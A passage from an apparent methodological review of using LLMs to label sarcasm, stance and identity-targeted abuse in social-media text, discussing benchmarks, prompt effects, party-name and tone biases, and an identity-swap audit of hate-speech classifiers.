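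This result is now dated, and even at the time the comparison was closer than the averages suggest. GPT-4 beat RoBERTa on three of the six collections without seeing any examples. The averages also seem to mix two kinds of F1. GPT-4's scores are for the sarcastic class alone, while RoBERTa's appear to be macro-F1, the average over both classes. On iSarcasmEval, a collection of tweets labelled by their authors, RoBERTa's reported accuracy is too low to fit its precision and recall if those are for the sarcastic class alone. The published F1 scores on that collection are 39.8 for GPT-4 and 63.5 for RoBERTa. GPT-4's precision, recall and accuracy imply a macro-F1 of about 58, which would shrink the gap from 24 points to 6.

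GPT-4's errors were mostly tweets it wrongly labelled as sarcastic. About 38 of the 299 iSarcasmEval test tweets were sarcastic. GPT-4 found 34 of them, but its precision was only 25.6%, so it must have labelled about 133 tweets as sarcastic. A researcher counting its labels would have estimated that 44% of the tweets were sarcastic, when the true share was 13%. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 still found 34 but labelled only about 92 tweets as sarcastic.

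This LLM therefore flagged sarcasm too often rather than missing it, possibly in part because the prompt asked whether the text was sarcastic. In the Bengali comments discussed earlier, where the instructions made "not sarcastic" the default, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok flagged far too few comments as sarcastic. An error rate measured with one of these prompts may not hold for the other, or for a sentiment prompt that never mentions sarcasm.

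Some of the false alarms may be due to errors in the dataset's labels. Zhang and colleagues give "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as an example of model bias, because it is labelled "non-sarcastic" but GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all classified it as sarcastic. Many human readers would also read it as sarcastic.

Asking the LLMs to reason step by step did not help. GPT-4's average fell from 68.4 with two plain examples to 64.7 with examples that spelled out the reasoning, about where it had been with no examples at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people grasp sarcasm as a whole instead of deducing it. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, put that idea to the test on four collections. General step-by-step prompting cut GPT-4o's macro-F1 from 67.8 to 55.7 and barely changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.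 They then tried a prompt with three specific steps:

1. Identify the sentiment on the surface of the text.
2. Work out what the writer really means, using style, punctuation and common sense.
3. Label the text sarcastic if the two don't match.

With this prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 70.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 73.3 to 74.7. Claude improved by 7 points on one set of tweets but lost 3 on a set of forum posts, and a small Llama model did not improve on average. This prompt also uses step-by-step reasoning, so the gains count against the theory that sarcasm can't be worked out in steps. Whether such reasoning helps seems to depend on which steps are used. Both larger models predate LLMs trained to reason at length before answering, so neither study is much of a guide to how those newer models behave.

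### Near-perfect scores and near-chance scores

Two benchmarks from 2026 appear to contradict each other. Several cheap LLMs catch every sarcastic post on one, while the best LLM gets a quarter of the answers right on the other.

The high scores come from ContentBench, the benchmark for which Haman wrote the very short prompt described earlier. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated its 1,000 posts about academic papers. Half of the posts form a "hard sarcasm" set of gushing praise for weak research. One post of the same type, from the other half, enthusiastically praises a correlation that holds in every analysis "provided participant 12 remains in the sample." Only 12 of the 59 models tested classified it as sarcastic. The others classified it as sincere praise, an error that reverses the sentiment label.

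Models differed widely in how much sarcasm they detected. In September 2025, five low-cost models found all 500 hard sarcastic posts: two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 Mini found 99%, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano found 4.6% with the same minimal reasoning setting. GPT-4o-mini found about 26%. Price was a poor guide to performance, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite cost $1.18 per 50,000 posts and GPT-5 Nano cost $0.98. A project that chose GPT-5 Nano for its lower price could have reversed the sentiment of nearly all such posts.

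The perfect scores may not carry over to real posts. Haman kept a post only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave it the same label, and then checked the labels himself. This removed the ambiguous cases, so a high score means agreement with three larger LLMs on posts they found clear. The posts also contain the evidence needed to recognise the sarcasm, since the weak result appears right next to the praise. Finally, the prompt listed and defined "sarcastic critique" as a possible answer, which an ordinary sentiment prompt would not do.

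The hard set contains only sarcastic posts, so a model that called everything sarcastic would also score 100%. The other half of the benchmark has 100 posts in each of five categories, including sincere praise. The five models with perfect scores on the hard set had macro-F1 scores between 0.959 and 0.996 on this half, so they were not calling everything sarcastic.

The low scores come from *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026), which tests a different task. Each of its 300 items describes a social situation and something a person says in it, and the labeller has to name the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Sixty of the items involve sarcasm. In one, a programmer's update has wiped out most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." The correct answer is sadness. A model that recognises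 the sarcasm but answers "anger" gets no credit, although both emotions would count as negative in a sentiment dataset. Models replied "sarcasm" ten times, which wasn't on the list, and the scoring converted this to "disgust".

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right on 25% of the items, and guessing would give 12.5%. Chun and colleagues compare this with a human figure of 54%, but that is the share of items on which exactly two of the three student annotators chose the same emotion, not an accuracy. All three agreed on another 14%, and on the remaining 31% they gave three different answers. A better comparison is how often a single annotator matched the final label, which was 61% overall and 64% on the sarcastic items, where the models averaged 15%. This still favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the label. The models seem worse at this task than the students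 were, but it is hard to say by how much.

Four models took both tests.

| Model | Hard sarcasm found (ContentBench) | Emotion correct, all items (CEI) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 20.7% |

Qwen2.5 7B beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on CEI but found none of the sarcasm on the other benchmark, which suggests that the two benchmarks don't both measure skill with sarcasm. Formatting explains part of the reversal, because 37% of Gemini's CEI answers and 28% of GPT-5 Mini's were unreadable and counted as wrong. Gemini was right on about 21% of its readable answers, much like the other models. CEI is evidence that LLMs and students often choose different words for the feelings behind indirect speech, but it provides little evidence that current LLMs mistake sarcastic complaints for praise.

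Neither benchmark contains posts that people wrote on a real platform. The Bengali comments came from one, and Gemini missed nearly all the sarcasm in them. That test used a different language, prompt and default rule, so it doesn't refute the ContentBench result. But a model that scores near-perfectly on tidy synthetic posts may still miss almost all the sarcasm in a real collection.

### Whether context helps

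A theory from linguistics explains why context should matter. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that someone who says "what a great movie" after a bad film is echoing an expectation that has failed. To recognize the sarcasm, the listener needs to know what the speaker thought of the film. The listener can't learn this from the sentence without already knowing that it is sarcastic, so they usually have to rely on the situation or on what they know about the speaker.

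Oprea and Magdy (2020) review this theory in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* and measure how much context helps human readers. They collected tweets from 30 British women and 30 American men, all aged 25 to 34. Each person again supplied one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets. Several groups of readers then labelled the tweets. In one condition they saw only the text, and in the other they opened the tweet on Twitter and considered the surrounding tweets and the author's profile. The table gives F1 for the sarcastic class.

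| Readers | British women's tweets: text only | With context | American men's tweets: text only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same age group, sex and country as author | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.498 |
| Same, but over 45 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.475 |
| Same, but from the other country | 0.606 | 0.649 | 0.476 | 0.502 |
| Same, but not native English speakers | 0.549 | 0.591 | 0.430 | 0.506 |
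| Different age group, sex and country | 0.526 | 0.601 | 0.404 | 0.498 |

Context helped little when readers resembled the author. With context, such readers found more of the sarcasm in the British women's tweets (72% instead of 63%), but they also mislabelled more non-sarcastic tweets as sarcastic, perhaps because they had been told to look for clues. The share of tweets they labelled sarcastic rose from about 24%, which was almost exactly right, to about 31%.

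Context helped most when readers differed from the author. With only the text, non-native speakers did significantly worse than readers like the author, but with context the difference was no longer significant. British women over 45 remained significantly worse at reading the younger women's tweets even with context. These results rest on 30 sarcastic tweets from each group of authors, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The readers were also human, and an LLM may use a profile or a thread quite differently.

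British and American readers did not differ significantly in this experiment, but larger cultural differences may matter more. *iSarcasm* describes an earlier study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had already labelled. Annotators from different countries disagreed more than those from the same country, and pairs of Indian annotators disagreed more than pairs of Americans. Reference labels for regional English therefore partly reflect where the annotator is from, and an LLM's label can be counted as an error even when it matches how the author's own community would read the post.

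An author's past tweets are a strong but risky guide to sarcasm. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) tested classifiers that used only a user's past tweets, without the tweet to be labelled. On tweets labelled by their hashtags, the best of these reached an F1 of 0.922, compared with 0.863 for a classifier that used the tweet itself. On a second set of tweets, the same method scored 0.478 with readers' labels and 0.797 with hashtag labels. Past tweets therefore predicted what users intended, or at least how they tagged their tweets, much better than how readers interpreted them.

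A classifier without access to a tweet's text can only distinguish between authors, so it labels tweets from often-sarcastic users as sarcastic even when they are sincere. An LLM that receives each user's history might make the same mistake. Its overall accuracy could rise even as it mislabelled sincere praise from these users, who may well differ from others in age or politics.

Adding the post being replied to is safer, because it concerns the one post and not the person. Bojić and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which adding the last message of a conversation significantly improved a trained classifier on Twitter data. In their own study, they classed "You've really outdone yourself this time" as strongly sarcastic, but gave raters only the sentence itself. It would be a compliment under a photo of a wedding cake, but not under an apology for a third cancelled train.

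The effect of images is harder to assess. The iSarcasm survey excluded tweets that needed a picture to make sense, so scores on that collection don't cover sarcasm that depends on an image, such as "lovely weather for a barbecue" posted above a photo of a flooded garden. Zhang and colleagues tested LLMs on posts that combined text and images. GPT-4V and two Chinese models did worse than trained classifiers, while a model that received similar labelled examples did better. But the researchers did not compare the same posts with and without their images, so their results don't show how much the images contributed.

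Adding the parent post or the image to an LLM labeller's input is a configuration change like any other. The experiment with human readers suggests checking for false alarms as well as misses, because extra context can reveal hidden sarcasm and still move the measured share of sarcastic posts further from the true share.

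## Stance, and why it is not sentiment

A labeller can recognise the sarcasm in a post and label its tone correctly, but still be wrong about what the author supports. Stance is whether a post supports a named target, opposes it or does neither. The target can be a person, an organisation, a policy or a claim. Someone who writes "Finally, we're leaving the EU!" is for Brexit and against EU membership, so the post gets opposite labels depending on which target the researcher names.

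The form of the target also affects accuracy. Li, Ning and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and other current models on Chinese conversations, and all five systems did worse when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's macro-F1 was 78.0 on noun phrases and 70.7 on claims. Part of the reason may be that claims can contain negations. For example, disagreeing with "the city should not raise fares" means supporting the rise.

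The label "neither" covers posts that have nothing to do with the target, report news about it without taking a side, or are too unclear to judge. A commuter who writes "Soaked to the skin waiting for the 14 again" is plainly unhappy but has taken no position on the fare rise. Separating "takes no position" from "cannot tell" in the codebook makes it easier to notice a drift like the one Kotte found on abortion, where small models labelled many opposing tweets "none".

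### Tone and stance in two sets of tweets

Bestvater and Monroe (2023), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, measured how often tone and stance diverge. Their first set contains 19,612 tweets about the Women's March, the protests of January 2017 against the incoming US administration. Two coders labelled the tone of the tweets and their stance toward the march, with no neutral option for either. All four combinations occur:

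| Stance toward the march | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | "Much respect to all the POWERFUL women standing and marching" (13,242 tweets) | "You do NOT have a blank check to roll-back decades of progress" (3,723 tweets) |
| Opposing | "I feel so blessed to live in the greatest country on earth" (494 tweets) | "This is gross and classless" (2,153 tweets) |

The author who feels blessed goes on to say that they see no need to protest.

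Tone and stance match in 78.5% of these tweets. Most mismatches are tweets from supporters who sound angry, as one would expect of a protest. Even with perfect tone labels, a researcher who counted positive tweets as approval would put support for the march at 70.0%, when the true figure is 86.5%. If they collected the negative tweets to study the march's opponents, 63% would come from supporters.

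The second set is much worse. It contains 3,660 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court, written while the Senate was hearing an accusation of sexual assault against him.

| Stance toward confirmation | Positive tone | Negative tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 521 | 1,467 | 1,988 |
| Opposing | 391 | 1,281 | 1,672 |
| Total | 912 | 2,748 | 3,660 |

Supporters of confirmation were angry about the accusation and the delay, and opponents were angry about the nominee. Tone matches stance in 49.2% of the tweets, which is no better than random guessing. A narrow majority (54.3%) supported confirmation, but using tone to measure stance would give an estimate of 24.9%, even if every tone label were correct.

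Tone was harder to label than stance in these tweets. Bestvater and Monroe report that the two coders, who both labelled 200 of the tweets, agreed on stance for 98% of them (a kappa of 0.95) but on tone for only 81% (a kappa of 0.30). In all 38 disagreements about tone, the first coder chose "positive" and the second "negative". One of these tweets was "Congratulations, Brett Kavanaugh! You've just won yourself another investigation." The first coder took the words at face value and the second recognised the sarcasm, but both knew that the author opposed his confirmation.

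### What the substitution does to a political conclusion

Researchers often want to know who holds an opinion as well as how common it is. Bestvater and Monroe placed authors on a scale from −2.5 (very liberal) to 2.5 (very conservative), using the accounts that each one followed, and estimated how approval of the Women's March changed along it. They did this with human stance labels, with a BERT classifier trained on stance labels, and with VADER, a word list that scores tone. Their published coefficients imply these chances that a tweet approves of the march:

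| Measure of approval | Liberal author (−2) | Conservative author (+2) |
|---|---|---|
| Human stance labels | 99.8% | 25% |
| BERT trained on stance | 94% | 43% |
| VADER tone score | 82% | 53% |

Liberals and conservatives differ by 75 points with the human labels and by 29 with the tone scores. Someone relying on tone would think that about half of quite conservative authors supported the march.

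VADER is a crude tool, so some of that shrinkage comes from mistakes about tone. Such mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because a BERT classifier trained on tone labels reached an F1 of 0.954 for tone on the Kavanaugh tweets, but only 0.582 when Bestvater and Monroe treated its output as stance. With its labels, the relationship between ideology and support for Kavanaugh disappeared. A researcher would have concluded, very wrongly, that liberals and conservatives disliked the nomination about equally. The same type of classifier trained on stance labels scored 0.938 and recovered a strong relationship.

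A better sentiment model than these old classifiers would not have helped, because the mismatch between sentiment and stance is in the human labels. Asking an LLM directly for stance toward a named target avoids substituting sentiment for stance. The answer still may not reflect the position the post expresses, because tone, a party's name or the author's writing style can also influence it.

### Tone as a shortcut

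*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B on three collections of English posts. It split each collection by tone and calculated recall for every stance label within each part. Among the negative posts, an LLM that infers stance from tone will find nearly all those that oppose the target but miss many that support it.

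Their bias measure starts from the standard deviation of these recalls:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i - \bar{r}\right)^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of stance labels, $r_i$ is the recall for label $i$, and $\bar{r}$ is the average recall. If an LLM finds 90% of the "against" posts, 70% of the "neither" posts and 50% of the "favor" posts, the result is 16.3 percentage points. If it finds the same share of each, the result is zero. The bias score is the average of this result over positive, neutral and negative posts.

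The table gives the scores for two of the collections, SemEval-2016 (tweets on topics such as abortion and atheism) and P-Stance (tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders).

| Prompt | GPT-3.5: SemEval | GPT-3.5: P-Stance | Llama 2: SemEval | Llama 2: P-Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | 27.1 | 23.7 | 17.8 | 23.4 |
| With a warning about tone | 23.8 | 23.5 | 19.2 | 24.9 |
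| With four reasoned examples | 18.1 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 22.8 |

Warning the models that tone is a misleading cue made little difference. The worked examples helped GPT-3.5 on SemEval and hurt Llama 2 by about as much.

An LLM that ignores tone but overuses "against" for every kind of post also gets a high score. A separate comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues provides better evidence. They subtracted each label's overall recall from its recall within each tone and found the expected pattern, with too much "favor" for positive posts and too much "against" for negative ones.

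Anyone with reference labels for both tone and stance can run a simpler version of this test on a current model by comparing how often it misses angry supporters and cheerful ones, then doing the same for opponents. A gap isn't conclusive, because angry supporters may also be harder for people to recognise. Rewriting the same posts in a different tone and checking whether the stance labels change would be a cleaner test, provided the rewriting preserves the stance.

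Li, Zhao and colleagues used rewritten posts to build a correction, which they call calibration:

1. The LLM labels a post's stance and explains its reasoning.
2. A small RoBERTa model reads the post, the label and the reasoning, and gives a final label.
3. To train the small model, the researchers use human-labelled posts and two kinds of rewrites by GPT-3.5. One kind changes the wording and tone but keeps the stance, and the other reverses the stance.

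On SemEval, this cut GPT-3.5's bias score from 18.1 to 11.3 and raised its F1 from 73.3 to 76.2. For targets absent from the training data, F1 rose only from 71.5 to 72.5. Without the rewrites, the correction reduced F1 on those targets to 61.4, so a project that trained it on ordinary labelled posts about one topic could make its labels on another topic worse. Some of the improvement on familiar targets may also come from the usual benefit of training a classifier on human stance labels, rather than from removing a bias.

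### Identical statements from different parties

Human coders rate a policy statement differently depending on which party they think wrote it. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer showed this in 2018 with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They replaced the party names with randomly chosen ones, so a coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" or the same sentence with another party's name. Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral toward immigration.

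Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model labelled every statement in five versions, one without a party and one for each of four parties. The models did this ten times at temperature 0, and the researchers kept the most common label. Their simplest statistical model implies the following shares:

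| Party named in the statement | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 56% | 22% |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 49% | 27% |
| None | 42% | 33% |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 40% | 35% |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 26% | 50% |

The statements are the same in every row. A study comparing the Greens with the Freedom Party would therefore find a 30-point gap in positive statements even if the two parties had published identical manifestos. If the manifestos did differ, part of the reported difference would still come from the positions the LLM already associates with these parties.

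Party names changed the human coders' labels only for the Greens and the Freedom Party. They changed the LLMs' labels for the two centrist parties as well, though only weakly for the People's Party. For a statement of average leaning, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by about 46 percentage points for the LLMs, compared with 22 for the human coders. The 46-point rise is much larger than the 14-point rise in the table because the table averages over all 200 statements, including many so clear that no party name would change the label. I would treat the twofold difference between the LLMs and the human coders as rough.

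Naming a party sometimes adds relevant information. The phrase "modern and objective" gives very little indication of a position on immigration, and a reader who knows that the Freedom Party wrote it can better guess what it means. But a label based on that guess describes the party's reputation as well as the statement, so the codebook has to specify which the researcher wants.

Nationality can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which a model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model was rating its own agreement rather than labelling stance, so the result only suggests what might happen when a labelling prompt includes an author's profile.

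The test needs no human labels. The researcher removes or swaps the party names in a sample of posts and counts how many labels change. Swapping works only where the name identifies the speaker. In "I'm voting Green", the party is the target, so the label should change with it.

### Dialect and simple wording

An LLM might also guess a writer's politics from how they write. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested for this with a measure called equal opportunity. For posts that really are against a target, it is the difference between two groups in how many the LLM recognises:

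$$\text{EO} = P(\hat{y}=\text{against} \mid y=\text{against},\, s=a) - P(\hat{y}=\text{against} \mid y=\text{against},\, s=\bar{a})$$

Here $y$ is the reference label, $\hat{y}$ is the LLM's label, and $s$ is the way of writing, either $a$ or anything else ($\bar{a}$). If an LLM correctly labels 70% of the opposing tweets in one dialect and 80% of the other opposing tweets, the gap is −0.10. The same formula applies to supportive posts.

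The models were GPT-3.5 and four small open ones: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Flan-T5-large. For dialect, the researchers used software to find tweets in African American English in the P-Stance collection and compared them with tweets in Standard American English. The average gap, ignoring its direction, ranged from 0.04 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for Mistral.

These gaps are small and may be due to chance. The software found only 339 tweets in African American English. If these were spread evenly over three politicians and two stances, each gap would be based on about 57 tweets, and chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. The clearest pattern for a single model came from Flan-T5, which was more likely to label tweets in African American English as against Trump. Dubreuil and colleagues say the dialect results show very little bias, although their abstract is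 more alarming.

The gaps between simple and complex wording were larger, averaging from 0.07 for Llama to 0.20 for Falcon. The researchers sorted texts by a readability score based on sentence length and syllables per word. In posts from a debate website, most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana when it was simply written, and Mistral's gap reached about −0.4. That large gap probably comes from few posts. The site had 626 posts on marijuana, 29% of them opposed, and about 11% of its posts on all topics were in the simplest group. If the same share applied to posts opposing marijuana, around 20 of them would be simply written.

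A researcher can run the same test on a current LLM by comparing recall between groups within each stance. Rewriting posts would again make the test cleaner, because simple posts may also state their position less clearly. I would not assume larger 2026 models share these particular stereotypes, but the study gives no evidence that they don't.

### Why accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Suppose two labellers sort 1,000 news articles into left and right. Half the articles are positive about some topic, half are negative, and tone is unrelated to ideology. Each labeller makes 200 mistakes. Labeller A's mistakes are random, while labeller B always errs toward "left" for positive articles and toward "right" for negative ones.

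| Articles labelled left | Truth | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive about the topic | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Negative about the topic | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Both labellers have an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.80, and both get the overall share of left-wing articles exactly right. But labeller B's errors create a false 40-point relationship between tone and ideology. Accuracy and F1 depend on how many labels are wrong, not on which articles have them, so the only way to see the difference is to break the errors down by tone.

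*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) looked for this problem in 1,265 news articles. Experts at AllSides, which rates the political leaning of news, had labelled each article left, center or right. Three models labelled the same articles: GPT-4o-mini, a version of it fine-tuned on such labels, and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama also scored each article's sentiment toward its topics. Chatterjee then estimated how much the ideology labels changed with sentiment, adjusting for the topics each article covered.

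The fine-tuned model was by far the most accurate, with a macro-F1 of 72.48 against 54.61 for Llama and 50.07 for the original GPT-4o-mini. Yet sentiment had a significant effect on its labels for three of nine topic groups, where it had no significant effect on the experts' labels. Articles more positive about social issues or foreign affairs tended to be labelled further left, and those more positive about topics from Trump's presidency further right. Chatterjee interprets this as a shortcut from sentiment to ideology that the model learned during fine-tuning.

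This is weak evidence about fine-tuning. The effects were tiny, at most 0.023 of the step between two categories per unit of sentiment. On foreign affairs, the experts' labels and the fine-tuned model's labels gave almost the same estimate (−0.014 and −0.013), but only the model's was statistically significant. The two sets of estimates differed in direction only for social issues and Trump's presidency. The original GPT-4o-mini's labels also produced one significant effect that the experts' labels did not.

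In an expanded version of the analysis, with 9,830 articles, the fine-tuned model instead came closest to the experts. The estimated effect of sentiment toward Trump was 0.043 with the experts' labels, 0.045 with the fine-tuned model's and 0.106 with Llama's. Llama's labels therefore gave an effect in the right direction but more than twice as large as the experts' labels did. The most accurate model gave the least distorted estimate in the larger sample, but nobody could have known that from its F1.

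### Where LLMs match people on stance

This does not mean LLMs are generally bad at stance. Gilardi's early comparison, in which ChatGPT beat crowd workers, included stance among its tasks. Vallejo Vera and Driggers also cite Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg, who found LLMs about as accurate as human coders on political texts in several languages.

A labeller that uses the shortcuts can still get good results like these when a post's position is explicit or when all the cues point the same way. "Vote her out, she's a disgrace" is negative in tone and opposed in stance, so a labeller that reads only the tone gets it right. Such a labeller would be right on 78.5% of the Women's March tweets. The shortcuts cause errors on posts where tone and stance conflict, and on vague texts like the Austrian manifesto statements, which contain too little information to outweigh a party's name.

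A post's stance can be clear even when its tone conflicts with it. The two human coders almost always agreed on stance in the Kavanaugh tweets, where tone did not help to identify it. The best current LLMs may also be able to identify stance in such posts. In the Chinese conversations that Li, Ning and colleagues used, a reply can support a target by attacking someone who criticised it. GPT-5.6 confused "favor" with "against" only 35 times there, compared with 373 for the decision model Jev. An LLM that relied heavily on tone would probably have made far more than 35 such errors.

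Cheaper models perform worse, though the gap may not show on an easy benchmark. The table gives macro-F1 on VAST, a collection of single English texts, and on the Chinese conversations.

| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 |

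On the English texts, all five models are within about four points of each other, and Jev costs about a fiftieth as much as GPT-5.6. On the conversations, the three cheaper models fall 15 to 20 points behind GPT-5.6. The conversations differ from the English texts in language as well as format, so the drop isn't all due to the difficulty of following replies.

The way researchers choose test posts can also favour explicit ones. *POLITISKY24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides LLM labels for the stance of more than 8,000 Bluesky users toward Trump and Kamala Harris, and reports 81% accuracy. The researchers chose test users by looking for people who had used particular hashtags, many as blunt as #TrumpWillSaveAmerica. Accuracy may be lower for users who never state their position so plainly. The labels also describe a user's whole history, so they can't be used as labels for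 the stance of a single post.

Information about the author can help an LLM label vague posts. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) cites an experiment by Sucu and colleagues in which adding such information to the prompt improved stance accuracy on a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%. Including it makes sense in a study of what individual users think, but in a study of how far two parties' supporters differ, it would let the LLM's expectations about those parties affect the result, as happened in the Austrian experiment.

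## Abuse aimed at groups: missed cases and unequal standards

The target of a post can also be a group of people. Identity-targeted abuse is hostility toward people because of a group they belong to, such as their sex, race, religion or sexuality. It often comes with negative feeling, rude wording or a personal insult, but it is different from all of these, as some invented posts about a bus service show:

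| Post | Tone | Rude wording | Insults a person | Attacks a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Forty minutes in the rain. So tired of this." | Negative | No | No | No |
| "Where is the bloody bus?" | Negative | Yes | No | No |
| "The driver on the 14 is an idiot." | Negative | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Women shouldn't be allowed to drive buses." | Negative | No | No | Yes |
| "Lovely quiet ride, not one immigrant on board." | Positive | No | No | Yes |

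Sentiment labelling puts the first four posts in one class and the last one with posts from satisfied customers. A researcher who has only these labels can't tell whether a rise in negative posts comes from late buses or from attacks on women drivers.

Systems built to detect abuse can also miss it when the wording is positive. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested sentences that call a group "great people" but refer to it by a slur. When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences hate scores between 0.86 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

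Definitions of hate speech also differ in which groups they cover. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows the United Nations definition, which concerns inherent characteristics such as race, religion and gender. *ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) also counts hostility toward political groups and occupations, and political targets make up 76% of the hate in its Persian tweets. A codebook therefore has to list the groups it covers and specify whether abuse of one person counts as hate speech when it only mentions the person's group.

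### One standard for every group

Researchers often want to know which groups receive the most abuse. That comparison requires measurement invariance, meaning that a measure applies the same standard to every group. Suppose a labeller makes no false alarms but misses 10% of the abuse aimed at one group and 40% of the abuse aimed at another. If each group receives 100 abusive posts, the labeller will find 90 for the first and 60 for the second, so the first group will appear to receive 50% more abuse.

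A clean test for invariance keeps the sentence fixed and changes only the group. Comparing error rates on ordinary posts is not enough, because posts about Muslims may contain more slurs or sarcasm than posts about women, and a labeller with a single standard would then still make more errors on one set than on the other.

### The identity-swap audit

Wang and Song ran this test in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English statements that people have checked and labelled as hateful or not. Many of the statements come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. The audit had four steps:

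1. Wang and Song selected the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with the same seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not.
2. On 24 and 25 September 2026, they had four models label every statement at temperature 0, with a confidence score and a brief reason. The prompt named hate speech as the subject but did not define it.
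3. For each template, they compared a model's errors on one group with its errors on the other six.
4. Where a model missed the statement about one group but caught it for another, they compared the two reasons.

The measure in the third step is called excess error:

$$\text{excess error for group } g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - \frac{s_i}{6}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of templates. For template $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the model mislabels the version about group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is how many of the other six versions it mislabels. The result is an excess miss rate when calculated over the hateful templates.

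One template reads "I really can't stand [group] like you." The model Hy4 Preview missed the version about women and labelled the other six correctly, so this template adds 1 − 0/6 = 1 to the sum for women. For each of the other groups, it adds 0 − 1/6, or about −0.17. If Hy4 had missed all seven versions, the template would have added 1 − 6/6 = 0 for every group, because a sentence that is equally hard for every group is not evidence of unequal standards. Each group's sum is then divided by 325, the number of hateful templates, to give an average.

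| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Excess miss rate for women (points) | Templates missed for women but caught for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 30 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | 2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of hateful and harmless statements that a model labels correctly. All four models score above 0.95, which would pass most validation checks. The lowest-scoring model has the smallest gap between women and the other groups, and the highest-scoring model has the second-largest. Balanced accuracy is a poor guide to this gap because women are only one of seven groups. Hy4's 30 misses are 1.3% of the 2,275 hateful statements in the shared templates, and hateful statements count for only half of the score.

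The gaps for Hy4 (95% interval 5.4 to 11.2 points), DeepSeek (2.3 to 6.6 points) and GLM are statistically significant, but MiniMax's is not. Immigrants were the only other group with a significant excess miss rate, at 2.9 points for Hy4.

Hy4 missed between 9% and 10% of the hateful templates when they named women, compared with about 1% for an average other group. Out of 1,000 such statements about each, it would find about 905 of those about women and 990 of those about the other group. This error would be modest in a study of how common abuse is, but it would matter more in a study claiming that women receive slightly less abuse than other groups. In the 2021 study that introduced HateCheck, classifiers based on BERT also missed abuse of women more often than abuse of other groups.

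### Group hostility recast as personal dislike

The models' explanations suggest how their standard changes with the target. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of a specific individual, without dehumanisation or calls for violence. It labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech, describing it as aversion to a group based on gender identity.

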